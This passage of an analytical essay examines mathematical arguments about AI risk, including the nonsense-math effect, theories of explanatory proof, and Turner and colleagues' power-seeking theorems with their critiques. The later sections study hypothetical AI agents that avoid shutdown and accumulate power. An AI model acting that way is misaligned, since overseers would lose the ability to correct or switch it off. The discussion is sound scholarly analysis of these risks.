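Each requirement makes the model more complicated. For a rigorous result, Kovarik and colleagues also want experts to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly optimal. This is possible for simple Markov decision processes and some kinds of poker, but not for anything close to the real world. They conclude that if AI poses a risk of extinction, existing scientific methods might be unable to detect it.

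The lack of a proof of danger in a rigorous model should reassure us only to the extent that such a proof would be more likely to exist if the danger were real. Some people argue that somebody would have found one by now. But many models couldn't show the danger even if it were real. Chess, for example, has no outcome that represents human extinction, so an analysis of chess would find no extinction whether AI is dangerous or not, and gives us no evidence either way. If Kovarik and colleagues are right, most models that theorists can fully analyze are like chess in this respect.

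The argument also weakens formal evidence that AI is dangerous. A theorist could label one square of a grid "extinction" and prove that most goals lead an agent there, but this model would fail the requirements too.

The requirement about strategies seems too strong, because we can sometimes prove how perfect play ends without knowing how to play perfectly. In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones to connect opposite sides of the board, and a draw is impossible. John Nash showed that the first player can always win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could win by placing a stone anywhere and then following that strategy, since an extra stone never hurts. Nobody knows a complete winning strategy for large boards.

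The suggestion that the risk may be invisible to science also goes further than the table supports. The requirements apply to a model of the whole argument, and Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could study parts of the argument separately. For example, an experiment can test whether an AI system gets around a restriction without modeling extinction. Such experiments are more informative on more capable systems, which may be more dangerous to build.

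### The prestige of equations

Koblitz worried that people use mathematics to "mystify and intimidate" the public. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested whether mathematics impresses people even when it is meaningless. Eriksson recruited 200 American adults online, all with postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research reports. Each read two abstracts from published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects job seekers, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

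Eriksson randomly chose one of two abstracts and added a sentence introducing a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the equation's symbols could stand for.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
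| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

Only the last three figures are statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson suspected that people without mathematical training couldn't judge the equation, but noted that the groups may differ in other ways.

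The overall effect is modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and comes from adding a single sentence. Findings of this kind also call for caution. Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen reported in 2018 that they had tried four times to replicate a similar claim, that a trivial chart makes people more likely to believe a drug works, and had found no such effect. But Eriksson cites a 2008 study in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychology more satisfying to non-experts, though not to neuroscientists.

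Most people who read alignment theorems have technical training, but they may still be misled by mathematics that adds little. Eriksson's result doesn't rule this out, because his equation was nonsense, which a trained reader can recognize. The proof that no program can detect every harmful program is valid, so checking the mathematics wouldn't reveal that the proof has little to do with AI.

Equations can also discourage readers. Tim Fawcett and Andrew Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, examined 649 papers on ecology and evolution published in 1998. Each additional equation per page of the main text was associated with 28% fewer citations overall, and 35% fewer from papers that weren't theoretical. They found no such drop for equations in an appendix. The study shows only a correlation, and papers with many equations may also have narrower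 subjects. Its findings are compatible with Eriksson's result, because people may admire an abstract with an equation and still not use the paper.

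## What makes a proof explanatory

Mathematicians often look for a new proof of a theorem they have already proved because they want to know why it is true. Philosophers call a proof explanatory if it shows this. Explanatory proofs are especially useful to people who already believe a theorem's conclusion, as many alignment theorists do, because they learn little from a proof that only confirms it.

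The usual example is the formula for the sum of the first n whole numbers:

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2.

One proof uses mathematical induction. The formula is right for n = 1, where it gives 1. If the formula is right for some number k, the first k numbers add up to k(k + 1)/2. Adding k + 1 then gives (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, which is the formula for k + 1. The formula is therefore right for every n.

In the other proof, we write the sum forwards and then backwards underneath. The first column contains 1 and n, the second contains 2 and n − 1, and every column adds up to n + 1. There are n columns, so the two copies total n(n + 1), and the sum is half of that.

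Both proofs are valid and short, but we have to know the formula before we can start the induction, whereas the pairing proof produces it. In *A Quasi-Interventionist Theory of Mathematical Explanation*, Gijsbers (2017) asks what a reader of each proof could do with the sum of the odd numbers, 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1). Someone who has read only the induction wouldn't know what formula to try, but a reader of the pairing proof can see that each column now adds up to 2n, so the sum is n².

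### Varying the theorem

*Sum of the first n positive integers* (Steiner, 1999) summarizes an account of explanatory proof that Steiner published about twenty years earlier. On this account, an explanatory proof depends on a "characterizing property", which distinguishes the object in the theorem from others of its family. If we substitute another member of the family and keep the idea of the proof, we should get a different theorem.

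His best example is the Pythagorean theorem. A line from the right angle of a triangle to the longest side, perpendicular to that side, divides the triangle into two smaller ones of the same shape as the whole. Triangles of the same shape have areas proportional to the squares of their longest sides, which here are a, b and c. The two small triangles fill the large one, so a² + b² = c².

Now suppose the angle is 120 degrees instead of 90, and the two shorter sides both have length 1. We can still cut off a triangle of the original shape along each shorter side, but each has a third of the total area, which leaves a third in the middle. So c² is 3, while a² + b² is 2. Working out the leftover area for any angle gives the law of cosines, which covers all triangles.

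Steiner's criterion seems to count too many proofs as explanatory. Delarivière, Frans and Van Kerkhove (2017), in *Mathematical Explanation*, repeat a proof of the Pythagorean theorem that starts from the law of cosines and uses the fact that the cosine of 90 degrees is zero. This proof meets the criterion because it depends on the right angle, and other angles give other theorems. But people usually prove the law of cosines from the Pythagorean theorem, as Steiner points out, and in that case the proof assumes what it should explain.

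The criterion also leaves out too much. Gijsbers notes that sequences other than the first n whole numbers have the symmetry that the pairing proof uses. For 2, 3, 7 and 8, the outer and inner pairs both add up to 10, so the sum is 4 × 10/2 = 20. Gijsbers therefore drops the characterizing property and keeps the idea of variation. On this view, we explain the formula by giving a general recipe: if every such pair in a sequence of n terms adds up to C, the sum is nC/2. This seems a clear improvement, because it shows that the result depends on the pairs having equal sums and not on the numbers being consecutive.

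### Using few patterns of argument

Philip Kitcher thought that whether an argument explains its conclusion depends on the rest of our knowledge. In his view, we should look for the set of argument patterns that yields the most conclusions from the fewest patterns, while restricting how the patterns can be filled in. An argument explains its conclusion if its pattern belongs to that set. The pairing recipe does well by this standard because it works for many sums. Carnap similarly considered concepts fruitful if they appear in many general laws.

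But a pattern can be widely useful without explaining much. In geometry, we can often prove a theorem by giving every point coordinates and working through the algebra. Lange (2016) argues in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs* that this method covers so many theorems that Kitcher would probably have to count it as explanatory, even when the feature responsible for the result is hard to see in the algebra.

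Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu tested Kitcher's account on Gregory Brumfiel's textbook on real closed fields, which are number systems that share the basic algebra of the real numbers. One method proves a theorem for the real numbers and then transfers it to all the other systems. Brumfiel refused to use it because such proofs "might logically prove a result, but they do not explain it". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008), Hafner and Mancosu found that Kitcher's account contradicted judgments like Brumfiel's. The encyclopedia adds that Kitcher was mainly asking how to organize a whole body of knowledge. An answer to that question doesn't tell us how to choose between two proofs of one theorem.

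### Calculator numbers and biased coins

On a calculator keypad, the digits 1 to 9 form a square. If you type the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal, in either direction, and then type them again in reverse, you get a number divisible by 37. For example, the column 1, 4, 7 gives 147741, which is 37 × 3,993. There are sixteen such numbers.

We could prove this with sixteen divisions, but it would still look like a coincidence. Lange prefers a proof that starts from the fact that the three digits are always evenly spaced, so we can write them as a, a + d and a + 2d. The number is then

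100,000a + 10,000(a + d) + 1,000(a + 2d) + 100(a + 2d) + 10(a + d) + a,

which simplifies to 111,111a + 12,210d, or 1221(91a + 10d). Since 1221 is 3 × 11 × 37, the whole number is divisible by 37. For 147741, a is 1 and d is 3, and 1221 × 121 is indeed 147741.

Divisibility by 37 turns out to depend on the even spacing of the digits and not on the keypad, which sixteen divisions would not have suggested. The digits 2, 4 and 6 are not in a line on the keypad, but 246642 is also divisible by 37. If the digits are a, b and c, the number abccba leaves the same remainder as 27(a − 2b + c) when we divide by 37. For single digits, that remainder is zero exactly when a − 2b + c is zero, which means that the digits are evenly spaced.

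On Lange's account, we ask why a theorem is true when one of its features strikes us, and a proof explains the theorem if it uses a similar feature of the problem. Calculator numbers are striking because they all share a property, so we want a proof that treats them all alike.

In another of his examples, the striking feature is a symmetry. A random-number generator picks a number p between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Someone makes a coin that lands heads with probability p and tosses it 2,000 times. Every number of heads from 0 to 2,000 has the same chance, 1/2001. We can prove this with calculus by averaging over all values of p, but the answer appears only after a long series of cancellations. The mathematician Paul Zeitz complained that this proof "magically produced" the answer.

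Zeitz's alternative replaces the tosses with 2,000 more numbers from the same generator. A number below p counts as heads, which happens with probability p, just as with the coin. The number of heads is then how many of the later values are smaller than p, the first value. Since all 2,001 values come from the same generator, the first is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, or in any other position. Each number of heads is therefore equally likely.

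People may find different features of a result striking depending on what they have just read. Suppose we prove the formula for 1 + … + n by pairing the numbers within a single copy of the sum. If n is odd, the middle number has no partner, so we need separate calculations for odd and even n, and it seems remarkable that both give the same formula. Writing the sum twice explains why they agree, because the numbers balance around (n + 1)/2 whether or not that is one of them. Lange accepts that beings who noticed different features should regard different proofs as explanatory.

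Lange has also argued that proofs by induction are generally not explanatory. If we can start at 1 and work upward, we can also start at 5 and work in both directions. If both proofs explained the formula, its truth for 1 would help explain its truth for 5, and its truth for 5 would help explain its truth for 1, which looks circular. Alan Baker replied that the two proofs need not be equally explanatory, which seems right because starting at 5 only complicates the proof. In his later paper, Lange considers induction partly explanatory because it treats every case alike except the first.

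### Euler's formula and the picture frame

Most of these accounts compare proofs of a theorem that nobody doubts. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, Lakatos (1963) considered what happens when a proof seems convincing and the theorem is false. His paper is a dialogue in which a teacher and students discuss Leonhard Euler's formula for polyhedra (solids with flat faces). The formula is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

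The teacher gives a proof that comes from the mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy.

1. Imagine that the solid is hollow, with a rubber surface. Remove one face and stretch the rest flat. This lowers F by 1, so we now have to show that V − E + F = 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so V − E + F stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one by one. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so V − E + F again stays the same.
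4. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The third step is wrong as it stands, because taking a triangle out of the middle removes only a face. We can repair the step by removing triangles from the boundary inward in a suitable order, so this counterexample leaves the formula intact. Other counterexamples refute the formula itself.

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F | What goes wrong |
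|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 | Nothing |
| Picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 | The surface won't stretch flat in step 1 |
| Cube with a smaller cube on top | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 | One face is a ring, and the first line across it in step 2 doesn't divide it |

One response is to insist that a picture frame isn't a real polyhedron, which Lakatos calls "monster-barring". One of his characters sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, which would protect the theorem by turning it into a relabeling. Another response is to restrict the theorem to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. That version is true but excludes other solids that satisfy the formula, such as an L-shaped block (12 − 18 + 8 = 2).

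Lakatos preferred to find the step of the proof that a counterexample violates and make it a condition of the theorem. Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, holds for any polyhedron whose surface we can stretch flat after removing a face, so long as every line between two corners of a face divides that face in two. Cauchy's proof relied on both conditions without stating them. Neither condition involves the number 2, so the improved theorem doesn't just rename the polyhedra that satisfy the formula.

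Economists used the line-by-line proof of the first welfare theorem in this way to find out why smoke causes trouble. A proof can therefore be valuable even if the original claim is false, because we can search its steps for the missing condition. Lakatos's method often leads to an explanatory proof, though it doesn't define one. Mathematicians later found that, for a solid with one connected surface and no ring-shaped faces, V − E + F is 2 − 2g, where g is the number of holes through it. A picture frame has one hole, which gives 0. We can now see how the result changes as we vary the object, as Steiner wanted.

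### Explanation as a source of understanding

Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía Ramos instead give a functional account, on which an explanation is whatever produces understanding when a reader takes it in properly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a proof is likely to do this if it directs attention to the important part, helps the reader organize new and old information into a coherent whole, and doesn't overload working memory. On this view, symmetry and unification matter because they help people understand, and other features could help just as much.

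Delarivière and colleagues likewise hold that a proof may explain a theorem to one reader but not to another. They define understanding as having certain abilities, such as identifying the key features of a proof, so feeling that you understand is not enough. The pairing proof meets this standard if its reader can then add up the odd numbers. D'Alessandro and Lehet, in *A Noetic Account of Explanation in Mathematics*, also tie explanation to understanding, but reject Inglis and Mejía Ramos's view that understanding consists of well-organized mental structures.

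These accounts fit alignment theory well in one respect, because a proof that helps readers think of new cases is useful whatever philosophers call it. But they make it harder to say what is wrong with Conant and Ashby's theorem, which left many readers feeling that they understood brains. Defining understanding by abilities rather than by a feeling makes the fault easier to identify, because those readers could not have used the theorem to tell a brain that contains a model from a putter fixed at one angle.

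Some mathematical explanations aren't proofs. D'Alessandro, in *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof*, gives the example of a textbook that explains why 12 is not the sum of two squares. The textbook cites without proof the theorem that a number is a sum of two squares only if every prime factor that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 appears an even number of times. Since 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, the factor 3 appears only once.

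Lange replies that a theorem explains its instances only if it has a proof that treats them all alike. D'Alessandro answers with the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems have no fast solution even though we can quickly check a proposed answer. Computer scientists say it would explain why they can't improve certain algorithms, although nobody has proved it or knows what a proof would look like. This is a good reply, and it also suggests that finding the right condition may sometimes be more illuminating than proving that the condition is enough.

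Michael Resnik and David Kushner doubted that any proof is explanatory in itself. In their view, people call a proof explanatory when it is the kind they happen to want. Lange objects that someone might want to see all sixteen calculator numbers divided by 37, but this wouldn't explain why they are all divisible by it. The disagreement is partly about what mathematicians do. Steiner wrote that they "routinely" distinguish proofs that explain, while Resnik and Kushner wrote that mathematicians "rarely" describe themselves as explaining anything.

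### Do mathematicians agree?

D'Alessandro (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Study Mathematical Practice*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro search 5,000 papers to find out how often mathematicians discuss explanation. About 735 papers remained after a second round of filtering. D'Alessandro estimated that about 3% of the original 5,000 clearly discuss why a result is true, or about 12% if borderline cases are included. These figures are rough, because D'Alessandro judged the quality of the examples by inspection and assumed that the papers followed the same proportions as the examples. They suggest that the practice is regular but uncommon.

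Mathematicians may still disagree about particular proofs. In a 2016 study, Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked 112 mathematicians to rate one proof on 20 adjectives, and the ratings did not agree closely. But "explanatory" was not one of the adjectives, and people are usually better at comparing two things than at rating one.

In *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) therefore used comparisons. They took nine arguments for the claim that if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4. They showed pairs of these arguments to 16 mathematicians in Auckland and 22 at Rutgers, and asked which better explained why the claim is true. Each person made 20 choices, 760 in total. The researchers then scored each argument with the Bradley–Terry method, which developers also use to fit reward models.

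| Argument | Score |
|---|---|
| Factorization, written as ordinary prose | 1.52 |
| Factorization in one line | 1.23 |
| Substituting y + 1 for x | 1.01 |
| Proof by contradiction | 0.78 |
| Assuming x is neither 1 nor 4 | 0.56 |
| Factorization in two columns, with every step | −0.18 |
| Taylor series | −0.25 |
| Diagram of a cube | −1.97 |
| Numerical solution by computer | −2.70 |

The researchers repeatedly split the mathematicians into two random groups, and the two groups' scores had an average correlation of 0.947. The scores from Auckland and Rutgers had a correlation of 0.909. This is strong evidence against the idea that each mathematician means something different by "explain". But group averages can correlate highly even if individuals often disagree. Some of the correlation may also come from the last two arguments, which scored far below the rest and which the researchers say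 may not count as proofs.

The proof by contradiction ranked well above the diagram, although philosophers have often said that diagrams explain and proofs by contradiction don't. One example of each is too few to settle the matter. The mathematicians' choices also seem to conflict with Lange's prediction that it makes no sense to ask why a result is true if nothing about it is striking, since this equation looks unremarkable. They had to choose one argument from each pair, but they probably wouldn't have chosen so consistently if the question had made no sense to them.

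The first and sixth arguments are the most informative pair. Mejía Ramos and colleagues consider them the same argument in different amounts of detail, and had told participants not to think about how an audience might receive the arguments. Still, the gap of 1.7 points implies that a mathematician would prefer the prose version about 85% of the time. The participants were probably judging, at least in part, how easy each argument was to follow. This favors the functional account as a description of how mathematicians use the word "explain", though it doesn't show that readability is what they ought to value. It also means a theorist can't rely on colleagues' sense that a proof is illuminating as evidence that it has identified the right assumptions.

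### Explaining a theorem and explaining the world

All these accounts are about why a theorem is true, but people who apply mathematics usually want to know why something happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with 81 stamps. The fact that 9 × 9 = 81 helps explain why the stamps fit into a square with nine rows, but not why the person has 81 stamps.

A more serious example is the periodical cicada, which emerges every 13 or 17 years, depending on the species. Some philosophers and biologists think these cycles evolved because 13 and 17 are prime. If a predator is common every 4 years, cicadas with a 12-year cycle could meet it every time they emerge, but cicadas with a 13-year cycle would meet it only once in 52 years. A good proof could show why prime cycles coincide less often with others. But to explain the cicadas' cycles, we also need evidence that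 predators or competitors with regular cycles existed and affected the cicadas' evolution.

According to D'Alessandro, Steiner believed that removing the physics from a mathematical explanation of a physical fact leaves an explanation of a mathematical truth. This seems too demanding. If someone asks why a triangular stack of cans with ten rows contains 55 cans, we can answer that the rows contain 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 cans. It makes no difference whether we add them by induction, by pairing or on a calculator. We may need only an unexplanatory proof to explain something in the world, though in some cases even an explanatory proof may not be enough.

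A theorem's conclusion may be true in a real case for an unrelated reason. If a law closes the factory whose smoke cost its neighbor more than the factory gained, the outcome is efficient, as in the first welfare theorem. But the theorem doesn't explain this outcome, because smoke still has no price. However clear the proof is, someone who offers it as an explanation has to show that its assumptions hold in that case and that the outcome depends on them. The laboratory markets based on Scarf's example came closer to meeting this standard, because prices there moved as the model predicted.

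## The power-seeking theorems

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would by default try to gather resources and computing power, because these help with almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, call such arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical". In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. On this view, even a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of π would have a use for more computers and a reason to stop people from switching it off.

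Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* separates two claims that Bostrom combines in his statement of the instrumental convergence thesis. The first is that things like power would be useful to agents with many different goals, and the second is that such agents are therefore likely to pursue those things. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but isn't likely to pursue it, because getting rich would take time Gallow would rather spend on other things.

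The first claim is easy to prove. If "power" means the ability to pursue your goals effectively at no cost, then power is useful by definition, and a theorem to that effect would only relabel the claim. Gallow points out that birthday candles that cost nothing are also useful by definition. Predicting what AI systems will do requires the second claim, and the best-known attempt to prove it is a series of theorems by Alexander Turner and several colleagues.

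### Three careers

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose each place an agent might end up has a reward that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent with only one place to go gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose the better of two places gets 2/3 on average, and one that can choose the best of three gets 3/4.

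In the last theorem of the paper's 2019 version, Turner tried to link power to what agents would do. The theorem divides a state's power among the paths that lead from it. Each path contributes the probability that it is the best path, multiplied by its average reward when it is the best. If one set of paths contributes 2K times as much power as another, the first set is at least K times as likely to contain the best path.

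With three equally promising paths, each is best a third of the time and yields 3/4 on average when it is, so each contributes 1/4. Two of them together contribute 1/2, twice as much as the third, so by the theorem they are at least as likely as the third to include the best path. But we already used those probabilities to calculate the contributions. Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that Turner had misinterpreted the result. Turner agreed in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* that it was "a bit tautological", because both sides of the equation implicitly depended on the same variable. McDermott's renaming test would have exposed this, since the definitions of "power" and "likely" already linked the two.

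Shah, who later became a co-author, also suggested an example in which the option that gives more power is less likely to be the best choice. Someone can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school, which leads to a third career but still allows college afterwards. Each career is equally likely to be the best, and any delay slightly reduces the reward.

| First step | Careers still open | Average reward of the best one | How often this is the best first step |
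|---|---|---|---|
| College | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Trade school | 3 | 3/4 | 1/3 |

Trade school gives more power, but going straight to college is the best move two times in three. If the best career requires college, trade school only wastes some time. If the third career is best, it beats the better of the other two by 1/4 on average. Power is an average, so it reflects the size of this advantage, whereas the last column shows only how often each choice is best.

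Informal arguments for instrumental convergence had assumed that most goals favor whatever leads to the most power. The example shows that this also depends on how far out of its way an agent must go to get that power. Turner still thought there was a good chance of proving a general theorem, but a year later conceded in *2019 Review Rewrite* (2020) that the relationship "just isn't true in general". Turner then looked for conditions under which it holds.

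### Counting permutations

The 2021 version of the paper defines power as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of (V(s) − R(s)).

R is a reward function, and V(s) is the largest total reward an agent could collect starting from state s. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

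Averaging over reward functions requires deciding how likely each one is, and the result can depend on that decision. If we were certain that an agent gets a reward only for being switched off, the "off" state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore replaced "likely" with a kind of counting that works whatever probabilities we start with.

Suppose a robot can switch itself off for good, or stay on and then settle permanently in the kitchen or the garden. Its reward depends only on where it ends up, and the three outcomes have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order.

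| Off | Kitchen | Garden | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six permutations. Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favor an action if, whatever rewards we start with, at least as many permutations favor it as favor the alternative. That majority can be narrow, so Turner then examined its size in *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. For example, if the robot could settle in any of 99 places, switching off would be best in one permutation in a hundred.

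The proof pairs each permutation of the rewards that makes switching off best with one that makes staying on best. When switching off is best, swapping the rewards of "off" and "kitchen" gives the kitchen the highest reward, so staying on becomes best. Each permutation that favors switching off has a different partner, so at least as many permutations favor staying on. Here more of them do, because the garden can also have the highest reward.

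In general, the options after one action must "contain a copy" of the options after the other. An option is a complete path, including when the agent is in each state. One set contains a copy of another if swapping some pairs of states turns every path in the second set into a path in the first. If some further conditions on which states the agent can reach also hold, most reward functions favor the first action, and for most of them it also leads to more power.

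As with the pairing proof for the sum of the first n whole numbers, we can see what would happen if we changed the problem. In the career example, two careers are available immediately after college. Only one is available immediately after trade school, and the others take a step longer, so no swap turns the college paths into trade school paths. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that most people should go to trade school. We can check the condition from a map of the environment, without knowing which action is best for any goal, so it is a real boundary condition, which the 2019 theorem lacked.

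### Avoiding shutdown

Few environments contain such exact copies. A second theorem covers more environments, but only for agents that maximize their average reward over an endless future. As *From single choice to successive choices* explains, that average depends only on the loop of states in which the agent ends up. Turner and colleagues prove that if there are at least three states in which the agent could stay forever, then for any one of them, most reward functions lead the agent to end up somewhere else. Shutdown is one such state, and an agent can't leave it, so an agent can end up elsewhere only if it avoids shutdown altogether.

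"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" illustrates the theorems with the video game *Pac-Man*, without its usual scoring. When a ghost is just to the player's left, moving left leads to a "game over" screen that lasts forever, while moving right keeps thousands of other endings available. Moving right is therefore optimal under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

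The theorems have several limits:

- They cover optimal agents in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal and that many real tasks are only partly observable.
- Irregular randomness can prevent one set of options from containing an exact copy of another. If the robot sometimes slips and ends up in the wrong room, staying on no longer guarantees any particular outcome, while switching off still does.
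- The theorem about first moves requires that the agent can reach the resulting states only by making one of the two moves we are comparing. This often fails if the agent can undo a move.
- The second theorem is about where agents end up, and doesn't establish how they get there. A robot that won't stay in the middle of a room forever may still pause there.

Later work relaxed the first limit. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the argument to "retargetable" decision-makers, which pursue different outcomes when someone changes their settings and need not be optimal. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar applied similar reasoning to trained agents.

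### What the theorems support

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the theorems support the wrong premise. He argues that predictions of catastrophe require many AI agents to seek so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity, whereas Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. He thinks shutdown avoidance matters mainly later in the argument, as an answer to people who say we could simply switch off a system that was trying to take over.

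This is correct, and Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it. They only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they write that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power. But a system that resists shutdown under most goals would be a serious problem even if it did not have the goal of taking over, because people would lose a way to correct their other mistakes.

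Thorstad's second objection is that permuting an agent's values doesn't tell us how the agent will behave. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with these values swapped would rob her, but Thorstad could not easily have turned out that way. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, three quarters of the permutations favor a crime, but Thorstad is no more likely to commit one.

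Turner and colleagues already accept that some permutations are more likely than others, since designers try to choose good reward functions, but they reply that it may still be hard to find reward functions that don't encourage dangerous power-seeking. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, answers that the theorem doesn't establish this difficulty, so they would have to argue for it separately. Thorstad is right about the theorem, but the comparison with a well-brought-up person assumes that training will be about as reliable as upbringing. As evidence, Thorstad cites a test in which GPT-4o, told to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, refused to give everyone tumors for research. This shows that the model could give the right answer, but it is much weaker evidence of how a more capable system would act.

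A trained system doesn't necessarily want its reward, as Turner's later complaint about the word "reward" implies. The theorems are about agents that maximize a reward function, so applying them to a trained system requires separate evidence about its goals.

### Dreamland

In his third objection, Thorstad uses the theorem's reasoning to reverse its conclusion. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent can do things like count sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of the options elsewhere, so most reward functions now favor entering it.

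If Dreamland has eight states, the robot can end up in ten states, those eight plus the kitchen and the garden. The highest reward falls on a Dreamland state in 80% of permutations, so staying on is best in only a fifth of them, down from two thirds.

Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem have two possible answers, both bad. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then developers could remove the danger by telling AI systems about Dreamland. If they instead say that a sophisticated agent would regard all the dream states as much the same, then they can't use the fact that "off" is only one state to infer that agents avoid shutdown.

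The second answer leads to a useful general check, the redescription test. We change how we write the model without changing what it describes, and see whether the result still holds. The first welfare theorem passes if we price apples by the dozen, because every cost comparison in the proof stays the same.

To apply the test to the robot, suppose that it has three bits of memory and chooses what to leave in them before it switches off. If we record the memory's contents as part of the state, "off" becomes eight states, and switching off is best in 80% of permutations, even though the robot has not changed. If we also record the memory when the robot is in the kitchen or the garden, there are 24 final states, and switching off is again best in a third of permutations. The count therefore depends on which states the modeler chooses to describe in detail. The Borda count was similarly sensitive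 to paraphrases.

This choice also affects the *Pac-Man* example, where each "game over" screen shows the final position. Dying later therefore counts as a different outcome from dying now. If every death led to the same blank screen, many of the thousands of alternatives would disappear.

The best reply to the first part of Thorstad's dilemma is that building Dreamland would change the agent's environment but wouldn't make the agent care about dreams. A robot that has learned to care about clean kitchens might be indifferent between all eight dream states, and wouldn't enter Dreamland just to have more of them. Developers would have to train it to care about dreams, so the remedy may not be as easy as Thorstad suggests.

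Defenders can use the same point to answer the second part, arguing that we should count two states as different only if the agent might care about the difference. Systems trained to do things in the world probably care more about differences in the world than about the contents of a switched-off memory. If so, staying on does offer more outcomes that matter to them. This seems a good argument for expecting many systems to avoid shutdown, but it relies on a premise about their goals. Turner and colleagues had counted permutations to avoid needing such a premise, but Dreamland shows that it was a hidden assumption.

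### Random desires

Gallow supposes that the goals of a superintelligent agent, Sia, are random, and asks what follows. He assumes we can learn nothing about how much she likes one possible world from how much she likes another. For any two actions in a one-off decision, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if one of them would make her rich.

Gallow finds three biases in what Sia would choose. One is that, given some further assumptions, when she has three or more actions available, she is more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. This is because the value of a coin toss between two worlds is the average of two random numbers. Such an average is less often extreme than a single random number, so it is less often the highest of several values.

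In many simple cases, she is also more likely to keep her present desires, because her future self will then choose what she now wants. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, disputes the general principle, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

The third bias is toward actions that allow more choices later, as Turner and colleagues would expect. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of four others, she will want today's about one time in five. But this bias can work against survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. A Sia who picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it is much more likely to play, because almost all possible plans begin with playing.

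Gallow also lets Sia care how an outcome comes about. She might not want to interrupt her calculation of π to take over the world, even if she could resume it later with more computers. Turner and colleagues leave out such preferences when they treat two routes to the same final state as equally good. Gallow concludes that the three biases "at best weakly support" the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

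### Which powers we can compare

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a core of the thesis without assuming a Markov decision process or rewards that add up over time. In the paper's model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. The lotteries available to it are the probability distributions over final outcomes that it could bring about. A random agent maximizes expected utility, and every permutation of its utilities across the outcomes is equally likely.

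In Tarsney's simplest definition, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some others. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position. The theorem comes close to just renaming the intuitive claim, because an agent that can still do everything it could before obviously can't do worse. An extra option that provokes a rival, as the incumbent's did, doesn't add power under this definition, because the agent loses an outcome it could have had before.

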